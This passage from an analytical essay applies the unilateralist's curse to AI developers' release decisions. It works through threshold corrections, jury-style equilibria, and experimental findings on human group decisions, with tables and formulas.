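A 2% threshold is therefore about right for a lone developer in this example, but ten developers should each use 0.85%. The group loses little by this when a system is safe. If the true risk is 1%, each developer will release the system only 43% of the time under the stricter threshold, but the chance that at least one of the ten will release it is still over 99%.

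The rule still helps if developers underestimate $N$ or some of them don't follow it. If ten developers each count only five, the group's chance of a wrong release is 9.8% instead of 5%. If nine follow the rule and the tenth keeps its 2% threshold, the chance is 8.8%, and if only half follow it, the chance is 23%. All three are below the 37% chance when nobody makes a correction.

A mistake about $\sigma$ is more serious. With $\sigma=2$, each of the ten would have to wait for an estimate below 0.07%.

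### Supposing that everyone else has declined

The 5% is arbitrary, and the rule ignores the benefits of a good release. A better correction considers only the cases where a developer's choice makes a difference. If somebody else is going to release anyway, holding back won't prevent it. A developer that cares only about the outcome should therefore decide as if all the others were holding back because they found the release too risky, even if it doesn't know what they think.

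In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits imported to Australia. Bostrom and colleagues note that many people could have done this, and that Austin reportedly expected "a few rabbits" to do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin could have asked why nobody else had brought in wild rabbits. The question would have helped him only if others had considered the idea and rejected it, since people who never thought about a step provide no evidence against it.

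Careful bidders at auctions make this kind of correction, which economists call bid shading. They bid what the item would be worth to them if they won, because winning would mean that every other bidder had valued it less.

Developer 3 in the opening example can do the same. It estimates a risk of 1.5%. We assume that $\sigma=1$ and that it had no earlier reason to expect one level of risk more than another. If its estimate is the lowest of three, it is on average 0.846 log-odds units too low, so Developer 3 should raise its estimate from 1.5% to 3.4%. If it is the lowest of ten, the correction is 1.539 and the estimate rises to 6.6%. Both corrected estimates are above 2%, so Developer 3 should hold back. If it assumes more specifically that every other developer's estimate was above 2%, the corrected estimates are 3.9% and 7.9%.

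The table of $e(N)$ therefore also gives the corrections developers should make. If they start without any leaning about the risk and all use the same cutoff, each should add $\sigma\,e(N)$ to its estimated log-odds and release only if the result is still below the threshold. This is because, when one developer's estimate is exactly at the cutoff and all the others are above it, that estimate is the lowest, so its optimistic error is the largest of the $N$ errors and averages $\sigma\,e(N)$.

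With a 2% threshold and $\sigma=1$, this gives:

| $N$ | Corrected cutoff | Chance of a release, true risk 10%: uncorrected | Corrected | True risk 1%: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.87% | 13% | 1.6% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 21% | 1.1% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.44% | 37% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.31% | 60% | 0.4% | 93% |

Once every developer makes the correction, a larger group is less likely to release the dangerous system and more likely to release the safe one.

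These cutoffs assume that a developer's risk estimate is the middle of its uncertainty, measured in log-odds. Strictly, a developer should use the average risk, which is higher because large possible risks pull it up. Using the average lowers the cutoff for ten developers from 0.44% to about 0.36%.

The correction formula in the earlier working paper would leave an agent's beliefs unchanged. Bostrom and colleagues give the probability that an agent is the deciding one, for a true value $V^*$, as the integral of $f(V-V^*)F(V-V^*)^{N-1}$ over all possible estimates $V$. That integral is $1/N$ whatever the true value is, because each of $N$ equal agents is equally likely to have the highest estimate. To calculate the correction, the agent has to keep its own estimate fixed and average only over what it doesn't know.

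### The optimal threshold

Developers usually have some idea of how valuable a step is likely to be before they examine it. In the main example of Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of steps follow a standard normal distribution, and so do the errors. Every agent acts when its estimate exceeds a common threshold $T$, and the best $T$ is the one that maximises the group's expected result:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} V f(V)\,\big[1-(1-F(V-T))^N\big]\,dV.$$

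The bracket is the chance that at least one agent acts on a step of value $V$. Bostrom and colleagues find that the optimal threshold is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. It is 0 for one agent because good and bad steps are equally common, so a positive estimate means the step is more likely to be good than bad.

We can check the case of two agents by hand. Let $x$ and $y$ be their estimates. The best guess of the true value from both is $(x+y)/3$, because the starting belief counts as a third estimate, equal to zero. An agent whose estimate is exactly $T$ should be indifferent between acting and waiting when the other agent holds back, so the other agent's estimates in those cases must average $-T$ to cancel the $T$.

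Given $x=T$, the other estimate $y$ is normal with mean $T/2$ and variance 3/2. (A variance of ½ comes from the remaining uncertainty about the true value and 1 from the other agent's error.) The average of such a variable when it falls below $T$ is

$$\frac T2-\sqrt{\frac32}\;\frac{f(T/\sqrt6)}{F(T/\sqrt6)}.$$

Setting this equal to $-T$ and rearranging gives

$$T\,F(T/\sqrt6)=\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,f(T/\sqrt6).$$

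At $T=0.54$ the left-hand side is 0.317 and the right-hand side is 0.318, so the published figure is correct.

Numerical integration extends the results to other group sizes:

| $N$ | Optimal threshold | $e(N)$ | Average value per step, threshold 0 | Average value, optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.282 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.257 | 0.320 |
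| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.233 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.211 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 0.144 | 0.345 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 0.090 | 0.354 |

The optimal threshold stays within about 0.03 of $e(N)$. A starting belief centred on zero therefore barely changes the simple correction, even when it is as informative as an agent's own estimate. A more pessimistic starting belief would raise the threshold further, but it would also raise it for a lone agent.

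The optimal threshold requires no communication. How much would the agents gain by talking to each other? Bostrom and colleagues compare several arrangements for five agents by plotting the payoff at each true value. Averaging over all true values gives:

| Rule for five agents | Average value per step |
|---|---|
| Each acts on a positive estimate | 0.211 |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 0.282 |
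| Each uses the optimal threshold | 0.332 |
| Majority vote | 0.352 |
| All share their estimates | 0.364 |
| Perfect knowledge of the true value | 0.399 |

Most of the possible improvement over naive action comes from the threshold alone. A majority vote does slightly better, and nobody has to know $\sigma$ or calculate a cutoff. As an example of letting one agent decide, Bostrom and colleagues describe a norm under which only the tallest may act. They don't expect it to become popular. It removes the bias towards action but wastes everyone else's information.

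### When every agent reasons this way

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on juries is the source of the objection that rational agents would abandon the naive rule and so escape most of the curse. When a conviction needs a unanimous vote, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict.

Suppose 15 agents are each considering a step that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time, and wants to act if the step is more likely good than bad. First assume that they all follow their signals. An agent with a favourable signal then supposes that the other 14 have held back, which would mean that all 14 got unfavourable signals. One of these cancels the agent's own signal, and each of the other 13 triples the odds against the step. The odds against it are then $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, to one, so the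 agent should hold back.

But the other agents can work this out too. If every agent holds back whatever its signal, the others' inaction is no longer evidence. The agent then has only its own signal, which gives a 75% chance that the step is good, so it should act.

Neither rule is stable if everyone follows it. When all the agents use the same strategy, the stable outcome (an equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone) is for an agent with a favourable signal to act only some of the time. Let $a$ be the probability that it does, and $p$ the accuracy of the signals. The agent has to be indifferent between acting and waiting, given that nobody else acts:

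$$p\,(1-pa)^{N-1}=(1-p)\,\big(1-(1-p)a\big)^{N-1}.$$

For 15 agents and $p=0.75$, this gives $a=14.5\%$. Agents with unfavourable signals never act.

| Rule | Bad step taken | Good step missed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 follow their signals | 98.7% | almost never |
| 15 agents in equilibrium | 43% | 18% |
| Equilibrium with very many agents | 42% | 19% |
| One agent decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote of 15 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

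So the chance of a wrong step tends to about 42% instead of 100%, but as a result the group misses about 19% of the good steps. This is a large improvement on naive behaviour but still a poor result for 15 people with independent evidence. If we average the two error rates, the group is wrong 30% of the time, while a single agent deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time.

This is partly because of the signals: an agent can never be more than 75% sure from its own evidence, however carefully it thinks. If the signals were 90% accurate, the limits would fall to 24% for bad steps taken and 8% for good steps missed. In the model with normal errors, an agent can wait for an unusually strong estimate, and the average result keeps improving as the group grows from one agent to twenty.

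The assumption of equal stakes also fits an AI release poorly. Suppose instead that ten developers each want to be 98% sure that a system is safe, and that their tests are 99% accurate. If each follows its own test, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system is 9.6%. In equilibrium, that chance falls to 0.8%, but the group fails to release a safe system 45% of the time. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 49 times as bad as a success is good would accept that tradeoff.

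### What a developer needs to know

These results assume that developers start from the same beliefs, know how many others there are, and want the same thing. Knowing the exact number matters least, since a rough count gives most of the benefit of the correction. In the model with normal errors, if ten agents all think there are five of them, they use a threshold of 1.13 instead of 1.51. Their average result is then 0.327, compared with 0.345 at the correct threshold and 0.144 with no correction.

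Starting beliefs are harder to deal with. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents can't disagree if they start from identical beliefs and all know what the others now think, all know that they all know it, and so on. They add that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is questionable. A developer may think its rivals are cautious because they are pessimistic by temperament, which would make their caution weaker evidence of danger.

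If a developer with an estimate of 1.5% takes its nine rivals' judgement to be as good as its own and supposes that they all put the risk above 2%, its corrected estimate is 7.9%. If it thinks their log-odds are typically one unit too high, the corrected estimate is 4.4%. It would have to believe that their log-odds were about three units too high before its corrected estimate fell below 2% again. That is a bigger difference than the 2.1 units between the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. So the correction can matter even if the developers' starting beliefs differ, as long as the developer gives its rivals' judgement some weight.

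The adjustment can also go the other way. If people who found AI companies tend to be optimists, their reluctance to release a system is stronger evidence that it is dangerous. A developer that thinks the other nine underestimate the log-odds by one unit should treat its 1.5% estimate as 15%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that developers share the same aims. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats wanting to win the race as a reason to deploy early. A developer that wants to win cares about who releases, so its choice matters even when another developer would release anyway. It can then no longer consider only the case where all the others decline.

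Followers may be four to seven months behind the leader, so if they haven't released a similar system, they may not have built one yet. The leader has to imagine what they would decide if they had the system and its test results. Under the third norm that Bostrom and colleagues propose, an agent acts only if it believes that a majority of those able to act would vote in favour. This works without communication, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, and an optimist who makes that mistake will still go ahead.

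Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can carry out the full calculation, because humans only approximate rational agents and can seldom put a single number on the value of a real decision. They see more promise in norms and institutions, such as the moratorium that American microbiologists agreed on in 1974. Instead of each deciding separately, the microbiologists jointly paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they settled on guidelines.

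Removing the curse could also make matters worse if other pressures already make people too reluctant to act alone, as Bostrom and colleagues point out in the working paper. For example, scholars in past centuries may have deferred so much to authority that the curse partly offset this. It is harder to argue that AI companies are too reluctant to release their models, given the money and prestige that come with a release.

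Armstrong (2016) names three areas where it is important to account for the curse: tail risks (very unlikely but extremely harmful events), under-regulated fields and new technologies. One example is research that altered flu viruses, which might escape from a laboratory or help bioterrorists. When challenged by critics, the researchers tended to rely on standard safety assessments such as internal reviews. A frontier AI release arguably falls into all three areas. An internal review can make a developer's estimate less noisy, but it doesn't correct for the possibility that other developers reviewed the same step and rejected it.

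### Whether people make the correction

In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, people often failed to make this correction, although the wish to avoid sole responsibility sometimes held them back from acting. Participants included lawyers and judges, and three supplemental studies added 847 people. The researchers start from a real case in which one team synthesised the horsepox genome and published it, although others might have refrained for fear of helping bioterrorists. Caviola, one of the four researchers, lists a version of the paper subtitled "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning", which attributes such decisions to how people think about the problem rather than what they want.

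The economic game in the fifth experiment is simple enough to compare with the theory. *Unilateralist* (Baldava, 2025) rebuilt it as a computer simulation. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each member receives a private signal that points to one of the boxes and has a strength between 51 and 100. A signal of strength 80 is right 80% of the time. Before seeing the signal, each member sets the minimum strength at which they would impose box B.

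We can work out the equilibrium threshold $T$, written as a fraction. A member whose signal points to B with strength exactly $T$ has odds of $T/(1-T)$ in favour of B. Another member stays silent with probability $T^2$ if B is right and $T(2-T)$ if A is right. Each silent member therefore divides the odds by $(2-T)/T$, and the first member is indifferent when

$$\frac{T}{1-T}=\left(\frac{2-T}{T}\right)^{N-1}.$$

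This gives 50% for one person and two thirds for two people. Baldava instead uses a fitted curve for the equilibrium, which is within about one percentage point of these exact values.

To model what people do, Baldava approximates the experimental data with a bell curve of thresholds. For groups of three playing for one cent, the average threshold is 75.8 and the standard deviation is 13.5. Each further group member adds only 0.025 points to the average, and raising the reward to one dollar adds 4.4. The table's calculations are rough because they use these third-party approximations.

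| Group size | Equilibrium threshold | Typical threshold at 1 cent | Wrong box imposed: equilibrium | People, 1 cent | People, 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 19% | 21% | 16% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 12% | 54% | 44% |
| 20 | 93% | 76% | 9% | 78% | 67% |

(The percentages for the wrong box are for rounds in which A was right.)

In groups of three, the average person is about as cautious as the theory recommends. This is probably luck, because people hardly raise their thresholds as the group grows. In groups of ten, the typical threshold is 13 points too low, and the group finds the right box about 73% of the time, compared with 89% in equilibrium. One member deciding alone would be right about 75% of the time, so the group does slightly worse with ten people's information than with one person's.

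The effect of the reward is consistent with people wanting to avoid sole responsibility. In theory, the size of the prize shouldn't affect the threshold, because it raises the cost of both kinds of mistake equally, but people become more cautious when more money is at stake. In groups of three playing for a dollar, they are too cautious and miss the reward in box B about 28% of the time, compared with 17% in equilibrium. In larger groups, the extra caution makes up only a small part of the shortfall in caution. This agrees with Lewis and colleagues' finding that responsibility reduces the problem when few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

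Five leading developers considering a catastrophic risk seem to fit that description. But the game tests individuals, and companies decide in groups. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* investigates whether belonging to a group protects people from regret and blame, as when a doctor can show that colleagues confirmed a diagnosis. A committee that decides on a release may produce a less noisy estimate than any member would alone, but each member may also feel less responsible for the result.
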